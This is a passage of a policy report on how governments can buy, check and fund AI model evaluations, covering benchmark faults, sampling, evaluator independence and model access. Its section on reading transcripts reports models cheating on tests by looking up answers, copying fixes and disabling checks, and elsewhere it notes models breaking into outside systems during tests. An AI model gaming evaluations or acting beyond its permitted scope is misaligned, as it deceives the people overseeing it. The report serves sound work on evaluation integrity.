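OpenAI has an interest in the result, because blaming the test makes its models' failures look better. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which judged 15 to 24 per cent of it unsolvable. OpenAI also reported, against its own interest, that its models had memorised answers.

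The FrontierMath result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on expert review. Mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that, after people checked the flagged problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. If both reviews counted the same kinds of error, the earlier reviewers noticed only about an eighth of them (5 ÷ 42). The earlier reviewers may have counted only serious errors, in which case they did better than this estimate suggests.

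Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed much the same. A company could have used the faulty version to check whether it was ahead of its rivals, but a government that had set a threshold at a particular score would have needed the corrected one.

These three tests are famous ones in coding and mathematics, not a random sample. A government's private tests could be better, because specialists write them for the purpose instead of adapting old bug reports, or worse, because far fewer people see them. A buyer could reasonably assume a fault rate of 10 to 30 per cent before checking.

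### An acceptance procedure

The ministry can catch most of these faults before it pays, as long as the contract lists the checks from the start.

The first document is a specification. It covers the ability under test, the agent's tools and time limits, what counts as a pass, and the exact rules the agent will see. In AISI's standard for autonomous-systems evaluations, Black and colleagues recommend testing one ability at a time and avoiding strict answer formats unrelated to that ability. Rules are easy to get wrong. CAISI discovered that it had never told models not to look up the answers to its hacking puzzles online. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up "any additional information" about a flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable.

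Next, the evaluator supplies a reference solution that completes each task and gets full marks. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends a simple version of this. AISI's standard requires only one completed task, or one in each category. An evaluation with 40 tasks in a single category could therefore meet the standard even if 39 of them were impossible, unless the reviewer noticed.

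A reference solution shows that a task is possible, but not that the scoring is fair. The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified, for example, accept the original programmer's fix but might still reject other correct fixes. The ministry should also ask for a second correct solution that uses a different method, and for several wrong ones. If a script passes a flight-booking task by booking every flight to Lisbon, the scoring needs to be fixed. The agent must not have access to any of these solutions. In one case, agents found an answer in one of CAISI's configuration files.

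People who haven't seen the solutions then try the tasks. For example, if two sensible office workers book different flights for the same task and can both defend their choices, the instructions are ambiguous. The standard also recommends that evaluators ask an expert how she would do the task, because experts often have their own tools that make the task much easier than it looks.

After that, the evaluator runs the tasks on several models, including a weak one. A task that every strong model fails may be impossible, and one that the weak model passes may have a loophole. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Validity Review* checks whether a model could both succeed and fail at each item. If an AI model grades some of the answers, people should also grade 50 to 100 of those answers.

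These runs are also the best chance to catch weak elicitation. An engineer from the ministry or another evaluator could spend a week trying to raise the score with better prompts and tools, using only the tasks set aside for tuning. If the model then scores 75 per cent on the other tasks, compared with 64 using the original scaffold, that scaffold was poor.

Someone then has to read the transcripts, which record step by step what each agent did. AISI's standard requires the evaluator to check them for broken tools and connection errors. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* calls for a separate analysis of each model, but lets contributors use a random sample of 100 runs if there are more than 100.

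A second evaluator reviews the whole package and tries to run it using only the documentation. Adding reviewers may not be enough, since SWE-bench Verified had three for every problem and still contained faults. OpenAI found these by focusing on the problems that a strong model kept failing, so the reviewer should also see the failed attempts. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers had to form their own view of a task before reading the AI's analysis, which is a sensible precaution because people who start with somebody else's conclusion tend to agree with it.

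Then the ministry pays, as AISI did with its bounty. It could pay a small team part of the price earlier, for example once the reference solutions work.

The Inspect Evals collection has stopped taking in new evaluations. According to its *Technical Contribution Guide*, authors now keep their own code and add it to a register, and the collection no longer enforces its old code standards. A place on the register is therefore not proof of quality, but buyers can still copy the old standards into a contract.

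### Reading transcripts for cheating

CAISI had run too many tests to read every transcript, so in 2025 it built a tool that uses AI models to review them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each model gets the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. The model flags suspicious steps and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful cheat.

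There weren't many cases of models passing tasks without solving them as intended. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found answers online three times and o3 once. On 498 problems from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied a fix from a newer version of the program. o4-mini passed five problems without properly fixing them, in one case by disabling the internal check that a bug triggered instead of repairing the bug. CVE-Bench had worse problems, because several of its 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model exploited.

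Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, and none succeeded. CAISI warned that its tool could have missed some cheating.

Those were models from 2025 or earlier, and cheating may already be a bigger problem. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the coding test SWE-bench Pro and found that it had looked up the fix in 63 per cent of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed off the project histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. It didn't fall further because the model could solve most of the tasks where it had looked up the fix without doing so. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding models copying solutions, according to The Decoder's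 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Cutting off internet access can prevent cheating, but it can also stop a model from doing things that a real user would allow. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre decided to run coding tests entirely offline, but it allows software installation and a short list of approved websites for hacking tests. It also rewrote its instructions to agents to specify which shortcuts count as failure, and suggested having another AI model enforce the rules if violations are frequent.

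A public buyer's contract should require the evaluator to hand over all transcripts and solutions in a form that software can read. Otherwise the buyer will have to take the evaluator's word that the score is honest. Even an honest score can be too low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone can't show whether more engineering would have solved more tasks, and AISI increasingly analyses transcripts alongside its pass rates.

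### How many tasks to check

Full checks take time, so a buyer of a large set will want to examine a random sample. If a share *p* of the tasks is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one faulty task is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

If 30 per cent of the items in a delivery are faulty, checking ten at random will find at least one faulty item with a probability of 97 per cent. If 5 per cent are faulty, the probability is only 40 per cent. Ten checks are therefore enough to expose a very bad delivery, but finding no faults doesn't prove that the delivery is good.

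If 5 per cent of tasks are faulty, the buyer must check 59 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty task, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. This formula assumes a very large set, and smaller sets need fewer checks. The fund in the earlier example, with 159 tasks, would need 49 checks if eight were faulty. The ministry, with 40 tasks, would need 31 if two were faulty, so it may as well check them all.

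The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every fault in the tasks she checks. If she notices only half, a 5 per cent fault rate looks like 2.5 per cent, and she needs 119 checks instead of 59. FrontierMath's early reviewers may have noticed an even smaller share. Spending longer on each task can therefore help more than checking more tasks.

The buyer should draw the sample itself, after delivery, and decide beforehand what happens if it finds a fault. It would do better to make the evaluator review every task at the evaluator's expense, and then draw a new sample, than to reject the whole set. Rejection would be too harsh, because even if only 1 per cent of the tasks are faulty, a check of 59 tasks has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one fault.

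The buyer should use a random sample to estimate the fault rate, but random sampling is a poor way to find as many faults as possible. To find more, the buyer should check the tasks that strong models fail, as OpenAI did, and also those that weak models pass. The buyer should never combine the results of this targeted check with those of the random sample in one percentage.

### Which margin of error to report

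Even a test without faults can mislead if the report gives the wrong margin of error. NIST's 2026 guidance on this, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should explicitly choose a statistical model for analysing their results, which means stating what they assume about where the scores come from.

The choice makes a large difference in the flight-booking example. Suppose the model scored its 64 per cent because it always succeeds at half the thirty tasks and has a 28 per cent chance on each of its five attempts at the others. If the ministry cares only about these thirty tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 5 points. If the thirty tasks are a sample of all the bookings travellers might want, it is about 14 points, because another set of thirty could have been easier or harder.

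Running each task twenty times instead of five would cut the smaller margin to about 2.5 points, but the larger one only to 13. An evaluator can honestly report the smaller margin, but the ministry needs the larger one because it wants to regulate bookings in general. It should ask for the larger margin in the specification, and pay for more tasks before more attempts at each task.

### Paying for upkeep

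A test starts to lose value as soon as the buyer accepts it. AISI's standard recommends tasks hard enough that models won't master them for 12 to 24 months. That now looks optimistic, because leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to OpenAI. Once every model scores close to the maximum, the buyer can no longer use the test to tell which is more capable or how fast they are improving.

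Answers also leak over time, through publication, careless storage or the developer's own logs. AISI asks evaluators to put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the documentation. If a model can later recite the string, the documentation has probably ended up in its training data. A model's failure to recite it proves little, because somebody could have copied the tasks without the string. The buyer can also try OpenAI's method of asking a model to reproduce a task from a small hint.

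New models also find loopholes that older ones missed, so a test that passed every check in January may need another look in June.

Under an upkeep contract, the ministry could pay a fixed fee for repairs, with a deadline for each one, because a broken test is most disruptive in the week a new model arrives. It could also buy replacement tasks at an agreed price. Replacing ten of the test's forty tasks every year at £7,000 each would cost £70,000 a year. The ministry could also hold back a tenth of the original price, £28,000 of £280,000, until the test has worked on the next major model. Holding back more would give the evaluator more reason to build the test well, but it would bring back the cash-flow problem that keeps small teams away.

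Replacing tasks makes scores hard to compare over time, because a lower score may only mean that the new tasks are harder. The ministry should run both the old and new tasks on at least two models before it retires any old ones. Inspect Evals gives a task a new version number whenever a change could affect the results, and the ministry's contract should require the same. Tasks with adjustable difficulty, which AISI's standard recommends, last longer. The evaluator could add a second traveller or a missed connection without rebuilding the airline website.

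Upkeep depends on somebody answering the post. The independent auditor of SWE-bench Pro reported the faults to its maintainers and got no reply.

### Checking the buyer's own methods

All these checks compare a delivery with what the buyer asked for. If AISI sets the wrong threshold or misunderstands how a crime works, its contractors can deliver tests that pass every check and still lead to the wrong conclusion.

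In October 2025, AISI gave SaferAI a £63,543 contract to review AISI's risk assessment methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the public notice, describes the job in a single phrase, without specifying which methods SaferAI would examine or whether anyone outside government would see the result. At £600 a day, the money would buy about 106 days of work, enough to read AISI's documents carefully and interview its staff, but hardly enough to repeat its experiments. The contract was worth about a thousandth of AISI's budget that year. AISI chose the reviewer itself, though SaferAI is outside government and specialises in this kind of work.

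DSIT has since spent much more on measurement in general. According to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, will receive £10.5 million over four years from April 2026 to set up a centre for testing tools and good practice. The performance targets in the notice are at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. The laboratory could meet these targets without improving any evaluations. A better target would be the share of deliberately planted faults that its methods catch in tests.

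## Keeping evaluators independent of developers and of government

An evaluator whose test passes every check can still have reasons to please the developer or the government. The developer decides whether the evaluator can test an unreleased model, and may also be the evaluator's customer. The government buyer chooses the question and decides whether to renew the contract.

In arguing for outside testing, the AI Security Institute stresses freedom from conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test. An evaluator can report every result honestly and still mislead the public if someone else chose tests that avoid the serious risks.

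Developers have more power over most evaluators than governments do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship, with no uniform rules to protect evaluators. Evaluators benefit from access to unreleased models because it makes their reports newsworthy and helps them recruit staff, but in a voluntary system the developer can withdraw that access without giving a reason.

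Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how depending on the companies they test affects AI evaluators. The best evidence on testers in that position comes from factories in India.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, the state of Gujarat required certain heavily polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measured emissions on three visits a year and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution board. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

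In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the board's help. They randomly moved 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years and left the other 240 on the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, which they judged by comparing the auditors' readings with the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

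Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but when the colleges rechecked, they found that 59 per cent did. About 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal.

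The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, to between 5 and 6 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants on the old system make the estimated fall larger. If the researchers cap the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations.

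The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board, made nearly all the pollution cuts. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the board issued a closure warning or cut off its utilities over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent when a plant was up to half over the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the board was likely to act on them, and the same is probably true of AI evaluations.

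The sample was too small to test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing. They also argued that the changes depend on each other. An auditor can take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody rechecks them, and rechecks achieve little if auditors still win customers by being known as lenient.

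In 2015 the board adopted a version of the system across the state. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations in developing countries, also mentions random assignment and a fee set in advance. If the board left out the rechecks and bonuses, the experiment can't show how well the rest works without them. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

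### What a fund for AI evaluations could copy

Central payment is the easiest part to copy, because a public fund already pays its evaluators directly. But the fee has to cover the work. If a job needs six weeks of elicitation and the fund pays for only two, it will probably get results the evaluator hasn't done the work to support, much like an invented pollution reading.

Rechecking results is also practical. The buyer could have a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the tests. If repeating a test costs half as much as running it the first time, this adds 10 per cent to the testing budget.

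An evaluator that shades one result then has a 20 per cent chance that somebody will recheck it. If it shades *k* results, the chance of at least one recheck is

*1 − 0.8ᵏ*,

which is 89 per cent for ten results. The penalty matters as much as the probability. Suppose a kind result would protect a £100,000 contract with the developer. If a recheck always exposed the shading, the evaluator would still need to lose more than £500,000 when caught for honesty to pay, because it gets away with it four times out of five. A small buyer can't threaten a loss that large, so it would have to recheck more often or refuse evaluators with such contracts.

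A model's results also vary by chance more than a factory's paperwork does. In the flight-booking example, the score of 64 per cent had a margin of error of about 5 points on those thirty tasks, so two honest runs on the same tasks could differ by about 7 points by chance. The buyer should look for errors that repeatedly favour the same developer, and avoid punishing anyone for a single gap. It also has to reserve access for the recheck in advance, because the developer may withdraw an early version of the model after the first test.

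Accuracy bonuses are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Smoke contains a definite amount of particles, so a second reading is a fair check on the first. A model's maximum ability has no equally simple check. Two evaluators can agree perfectly because both used the same weak scaffold, so paying them to agree would be a mistake. The buyer could instead pay a bonus to whichever team gets the model to perform better with the same computing budget, provided its successes are genuine.

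Random assignment has two problems. The first is that there may be few qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and a standard way to take measurements, but in a field such as practical virology, only two or three groups may be able to build a good test. A draw between two groups still helps a little, since neither can promise a developer that it will get the job. The second problem is that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year in markets where auditors must spend heavily on getting to know each client.

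The other problem is that developers control access to their models. A Gujarat plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet about 30 per cent of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year. British and American developers provide access voluntarily, so they can refuse the evaluator that the draw selects. A buyer could get each developer to approve a pool of evaluators beforehand and allow later objections only for listed reasons, such as poor security or a rival's shareholding. It could also publish the number of objections. The European Commission is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses.

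### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI, a San Francisco company, earns most of its money by preparing training data for AI developers. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute made it the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale were to design the tests together, and developers could then have Scale test their models. Each developer would decide whether to send the results to the government, so it could keep a bad result private.

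Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* presented the arrangement as a way for governments to avoid building expensive testing facilities. Scale already had a conflict of interest, because the developers most likely to use the service were also possible customers for its data.

Four months later, Meta bought a large stake in Scale. It holds 49 per cent, according to *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026). Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Summer Yue, the research director who had praised the government agreement in Scale's announcement, also moved to Meta. Google and OpenAI reportedly began to move their data work elsewhere, presumably to keep their plans from a supplier part-owned by a rival.

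The government kept the partnership, and in October 2026, about 20 months after the announcement, Scale published DualChem, 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as the partnership's first benchmark. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on it. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. They usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. It is less clear whether any developers used the testing service that Scale advertised in 2025.

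The partnership appears to be a CRADA, a kind of research agreement in which the government can't contribute money, so Scale probably received no public money for this work. But it earns a lot from other government work. Gokmen reports that the Pentagon gave Scale a $500 million contract for data analysis in May 2026, after a $100 million contract the previous September.

The risk is that a company whose largest shareholder is a developer may both hold secret questions that all developers would like to see and mark their models' answers. Scale told FedScoop that the questions must be new to the models for the results to be trustworthy. None of this shows that Scale favoured Meta, but the government could reduce the risk by keeping the final questions itself, running Meta's models without Scale, and asking another evaluator to recheck a sample of the scores.

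### Two evaluators' funding policies

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, states that it hasn't accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it uses free model access and computing credits from them. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication because METR had received sensitive information.

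Epoch AI accepts commissions from developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's math benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of the o3 model, and that it should have pushed harder for openness. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Readers needed to know about the funding when OpenAI announced its own score, even though the funding doesn't make the problems bad.

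A public buyer could hire either organisation if it knew about such ties. It should ask every bidder for its income from each developer over the past three years, and count free computing at its market price. It should also ask about shares owned by senior staff and about job offers from developers, since an engineer may care more about her next job than about her employer's contracts. An evaluator that refuses all developer money usually depends on donations, and donors can also have shares in AI companies or strong opinions about them.

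### Pressure from government clients

A government that buys an evaluation rarely needs the model to pass, but its ministers may have a stake in the result because they have promised that AI is safe, courted the company's investment, or announced that a new test programme works. There is better evidence on how such political stakes affect ordinary policy research than AI evaluations.

*Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014) reports a survey of British academics who had done research for government departments. The group, made up of staff and students at the London School of Economics, interviewed 22 researchers before writing the questionnaire. It found 215 government-commissioned reports from 2005 onwards by searching online, and collected 357 academics' email addresses from these reports and university websites. It received 204 answers, a response rate of 57 per cent.

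Many departments tried to influence the final text. Nineteen per cent of the academics said the department had asked for more than two substantial changes to their findings, and 33 per cent said it had asked for one or two. Of the 89 who described their response, 74 per cent reached a compromise, 20 per cent simply made the changes and 5 per cent refused. Officials demanded that one researcher remove an analysis they had themselves requested, because it no longer showed the programme in the best light.

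These late demands for changes had no clear effect on the reports' overall conclusions. The few researchers who made every requested change were less likely to produce a supportive report than those whose departments asked for none, but the groups were too small to draw firm conclusions from this difference.

Who chose the questions at the start made a much bigger difference. When the researchers had set the precise questions, 23 per cent of the reports supported the government's policy, compared with 50 per cent when the department had set them and 57 per cent when the two sides had worked together. The first two groups contained 43 and 80 reports, so the 27-point difference between them has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 17 points. The difference is probably real but could be fairly small.

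Researchers also described how a department could influence an evaluation's findings without editing the report. One said officials had changed the entire sample of case studies, making it more likely to include people who sympathised with the policy. Another wasn't allowed to compare a programme with a realistic control group. A department could similarly skew an AI evaluation by requiring evaluators to test a model with its safeguards on when the concern is that the model could be stolen, or to compare it with world experts when the concern is misuse by amateurs.

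The survey has serious limits. Academics have a professional interest in appearing to resist pressure, and they judged for themselves whether their reports were supportive. Departments may also have written more precise questions for programmes that really did work better. The survey covers only academics because researchers at commercial firms didn't reply to the group's early approaches. A small company that builds evaluations may give in to pressure more easily, since it doesn't have the university salary that academics can usually fall back on.

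Some influence from a client is useful. An official can improve a test by pointing out that it uses the wrong attack. Pleger and Sager (2016) argue that evaluators should distinguish between kinds of pressure and influence instead of treating all contact with clients as a threat. A fair rule for AI evaluations would let the buyer correct facts and explain its needs, but not choose the conclusion or drop a comparison because the result is embarrassing.

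In the survey, researchers often found the department's own research managers helpful, and sometimes saw them as protecting the work from policy officials. AISI's technical staff could protect its contractors in the same way. This protection is weaker if the technical staff answer directly to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports such a worry about the American centre's informal link to the White House.

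### Registered plans and the right to publish

A contractor could preregister its tests, as AISI does, and deposit the dated plan with somebody outside the buyer's organisation. Readers can then ask why if the report leaves out a planned comparison. Elicitation has to stay flexible, so the contractor should record changes to it rather than commit to a fixed method.

For secret tests, the contractor can publish a hash of the test plan, a short code that software calculates from the document and that changes if anyone alters a word. Years later, an auditor with the right clearance can use the hash to check that the plan is the original, without making the plan public.

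Registering a plan doesn't prevent a badly chosen question, and the survey found the largest difference in the choice of questions. The buyer could give a small steering panel the power to add questions and approve the comparison group. Its members should include people who know the field but don't work for the buyer, the contractor or any developer. Some researchers in the survey had to defend critical findings before steering groups that included the people who ran the programme. A developer's representative on an AI panel would put evaluators in the same position. The panel should also advise on contract renewals, so that an evaluator doesn't need to please the official whose policy it has criticised.

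The evaluator also needs the right to publish. A sensible contract would let it release its report after, say, 60 days unless the buyer identifies specific passages that would help someone cause harm. The buyer would have to propose safer wording for each passage, and the panel would settle disagreements. British guidance on government social research gives departments 12 weeks to publish after they agree on a final report, so a deadline like this has precedent. Developers could have two weeks to check for factual errors and trade secrets, and the evaluator should disclose any changes it makes at their request.

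DSIT's standard agreement for Alignment Project grants is fairly generous to researchers. According to UK AISI, they own their results and the government gets a free licence to use them. But they may not reveal the government's confidential information, and the agreement's definition of confidential information includes what the parties develop during the project. A researcher could probably publish her own findings under these terms, but a sentence explicitly allowing it would help prevent disputes.

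Security concerns limit what the buyer can publish. If a model can explain how to make a virus more contagious, nobody should publish the transcript, and even a list of the questions it answered well could guide a terrorist. The buyer can usually publish the model's name, the date, the evaluator, the general subject and whether the result crossed the threshold. For the most dangerous subjects, the buyer may have to withhold even the threshold result until the developer has fixed the safeguards. Any delay should have an end date, and extending it should require the agreement of somebody other than the minister. Otherwise a government can use security as an excuse to hide a result that is only embarrassing.

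### Conflict-of-interest rules in Britain, Europe and America

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires a public buyer to identify conflicts of interest, keep them under review and prevent unfair advantages. If a conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage that the buyer can't remove, the buyer must exclude the supplier. But the Act defines these conflicts as those of ministers and people who act for the buyer in the purchase. It would cover an AISI official with shares in a bidder, or a consultant who writes the specification and then wants to bid, but it doesn't directly cover an evaluator that earns half its income from the developer whose model it will test.

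The contract has to deal with conflicts of interest. The government's standard call-off terms require suppliers to avoid actual and potential conflicts and to report them promptly, and the buyer can end the contract over one. DSIT's grant agreement for the Alignment Project forbids activities that could conflict with the recipient's obligations and requires procedures for handling both real and perceived bias.

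That agreement also requires a recipient to report a change of control, which includes a change in the ownership of more than 50 per cent of its voting shares. Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of Scale would probably not have counted. Agreements with evaluators should require notice whenever a developer buys more than a trivial number of the evaluator's shares or hires the person in charge of its tests.

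The EU looks more directly at the supplier. Its Financial Regulation bars contracts with bidders whose professional conflicting interests could harm the work. In 2020, the Commission hired BlackRock, a major investor in banks and oil companies, to study environmental rules for banking. The European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for not examining the conflict more rigorously, and the EU later tightened the rule. The rule applies to all six lots of the Commission's AI tender, but officials still decide which interests are serious enough to exclude a bidder.

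The independent experts the Commission can appoint under Article 92 of the AI Act face a stricter test. They need relevant expertise, must be able to work carefully and objectively, and must be independent of *any* provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. An expert with a Google contract could therefore be ineligible to test an OpenAI model. The Commission can choose these experts from the scientific panel, whose members must also publish a declaration of interests. Read strictly, the independence requirement would exclude many of the people who know most about the models, so the Commission may have to choose between a looser reading and a smaller pool of experts.

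American contracting officers have long had to look for organisational conflicts of interest before they award a contract. One kind is impaired objectivity, as when a company would judge its own products or a business partner's. The officer has to avoid, neutralise or reduce a serious conflict, though a senior official can waive the rule. A rewrite of the federal rulebook since 2025 has changed where and how these rules appear. However, a 2022 law requires the rulebook to contain definitions and contract clauses on these conflicts, so officials can't simply delete them.

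These rules apply to procurement contracts, not CRADAs. The law on CRADAs deals mainly with conflicts of interest among the government's own employees. If Scale's partnership is a CRADA, the conflict rules for contractors didn't automatically apply when Meta bought its stake. The centre could still add terms to such agreements on ownership and on access to the secret questions.

### Audits that developers pay for

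Six companies promised under the White House accord to hire external auditors, and from 2028 Illinois will require developers to undergo audits at their own expense. Anthropic has separately offered to let outside evaluators work more closely with its models, but Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

These arrangements have advantages over publicly funded evaluation. The companies that create the risk pay for the tests, and an auditor working inside a company may see training records and safety procedures that a government contractor never gets. Funding can also grow with the industry, whereas CAISSI has a very small budget.

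But an auditor that the company chooses is in roughly the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. They also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

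Reputation gives some protection, since an AI auditor that misses a disaster may never get another client. But a disaster may be years away, while the developer decides on next year's contract in a few months. Test results are also uncertain enough that a lenient auditor can interpret them in the developer's favour without lying. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test about how a model behaves outside the tested setting. The AI Security Institute considers evaluation too immature to certify that a system is safe.

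State-paid evaluators don't have this problem with developers, but they can have a similar one with ministers.

It would be better if whoever pays for an evaluation did not choose the evaluator. Developers could pay a levy into a central pool, as they already help fund the Alignment Project and carmakers help fund some American research on air pollution. A public body would choose the evaluator, set a fee that covers the work and order the rechecks, and the evaluator would have the right to publish its findings. Illinois could come close to this without spending much of its own money if it assigned the auditors or at least set their fees. If developers choose their auditors and negotiate the price, the state should recheck a good share of the results itself.

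## Giving contractors access to models and handling accidents

Even an independent, properly paid evaluator usually has to get the model it tests from the developer. The versions that reveal most about a model's abilities are also the riskiest to run. In 2026, models from four developers broke into outside organisations' systems during a contractor's tests.

### Four kinds of access

For the flight-booking test, the ministry's contractor can use the public interface by opening an account, accepting the developer's terms and paying like any other customer. The contractor then tests the same system the public uses, including its filters. But the developer can close the account, and its terms may forbid the attacks that a security test requires.

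Contractors need the developer's permission to test a model before its release or with reduced safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and training that teaches the model itself to refuse. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without classifiers but kept their safety training. A "helpful-only" version lacks that training too, so testing it shows more of what a criminal could do with a stolen model. An access agreement should name the safeguards that the developer will remove.

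Some tests need the model's safeguards switched on. Since May 2025, for example, AISI has been trying to get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI describes this as ongoing work that isn't tied to a single launch.

The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model offline, retrain it and study its inner workings. Developers of closed models rarely hand them over, because nobody could recover a stolen copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the evaluator still needs expensive computers to run it. In early 2026, NIST looked for companies that could host open-weight models for CAISI soon after their release. According to Hansen, NIST didn't want the hosts to keep data from the tests, and it considered reserving the contract for small businesses.

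### Why a government contract isn't enough

AISI can pay a company £5 million to test unreleased models, but it can't promise the company access to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI isn't a party to the contract. Even if AISI has access, it may not be allowed to share it. A developer could reasonably trust AISI's computers with a model but not those of a ten-person contractor.

The buyer should therefore get the developer's written consent before it awards the contract. The consent should name the contractor, the version of the model, the safeguards to be removed and the dates. The contract should also cover delays. If four engineers at £600 a day each wait two weeks for a model, their time costs £24,000. The contractor can't control the delay, so the buyer should pay for it or give the engineers a released model to work on in the meantime.

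CAISI's agreements with developers cover tests before and after release. According to NIST, the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified environments, which is useful when the test questions would reveal something about weapons. Evaluators from across government can take part. NIST didn't mention private contractors, which would need at least cleared staff and approved premises for classified work.

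Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model through its interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. If the developer refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power probably doesn't cover a model that is not yet on the European market, so the Commission may still depend on the developer's cooperation before a release. The power belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints for a particular evaluation, so a company that builds tests under the six-lot tender gets no right of its own to a developer's model. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators appropriate access, but the code leaves open what counts as appropriate.

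Software may eventually make some of these negotiations easier. NIST says CAISI and OpenMined will work with a tool called PySyft under their March 2026 agreement. Typically with this kind of tool, the evaluator writes its analysis code using fake data, the owner of the real data approves and runs the code, and only the agreed result leaves the owner's computers. This could suit a fixed list of questions with automatic scoring, but it is much less suitable for expert red teaming, because the expert has to read each answer before deciding what to try next. If the developer runs the code on its own computers, the evaluator also needs a way to stop the developer from reading the questions.

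### Security conditions and small suppliers

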